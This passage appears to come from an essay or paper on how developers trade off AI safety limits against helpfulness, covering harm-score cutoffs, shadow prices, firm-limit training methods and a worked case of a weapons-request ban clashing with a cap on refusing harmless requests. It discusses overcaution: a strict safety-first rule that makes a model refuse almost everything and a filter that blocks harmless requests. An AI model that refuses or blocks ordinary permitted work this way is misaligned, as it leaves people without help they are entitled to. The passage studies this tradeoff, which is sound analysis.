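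Someone still has to choose how strict the rule is. If safety always comes first and helpfulness only breaks ties, a refusal with a harm score of 0 ranks above a useful answer with a score of 0.0001, and the model refuses almost everything. To avoid this, the developer has to set a cutoff below which an answer counts as safe. Unless the scores separate harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, any cutoff allows some harm or blocks some harmless requests.

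Methods that enforce firm limits, such as that of Chittepu and colleagues, leave the same choice to the developer. In the method of Hounie and colleagues, a limit becomes absolute as the penalty for loosening it approaches infinity, but whoever uses the method still chooses the limit. Fable 5's biology filter shows how much this choice matters. Anthropic changed the filter to divert far fewer requests while keeping the ban on help with bioweapons.

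The reply is convincing about strictness, but it doesn't show that a model should weigh a ban against the benefits of each answer. A shadow price measures how much usefulness would be gained by loosening a limit slightly, which doesn't mean the model may exceed that limit. A developer can calculate a ban's shadow price, use it to decide how much to spend on a more accurate filter, and still refuse to loosen the ban.

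Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that adjustable welfare floors concentrate power in whoever sets them. They argue that ordinary RLHF already involves such choices but hides them in the selection of who compares the responses.

The ranking matters most when two limits can't both be met. Suppose a ban requires a filter to miss at most one weapons request in 1,000, and a refusal cap lets it block at most 1% of harmless requests, but the filter blocks 3% of them when set strictly enough to meet the ban. A developer who ranks the ban first will raise the cap, while one who weighs the ban against usefulness may accept more misses. Only a more accurate filter would meet both limits, so until one exists, the developer has to choose which one to relax.
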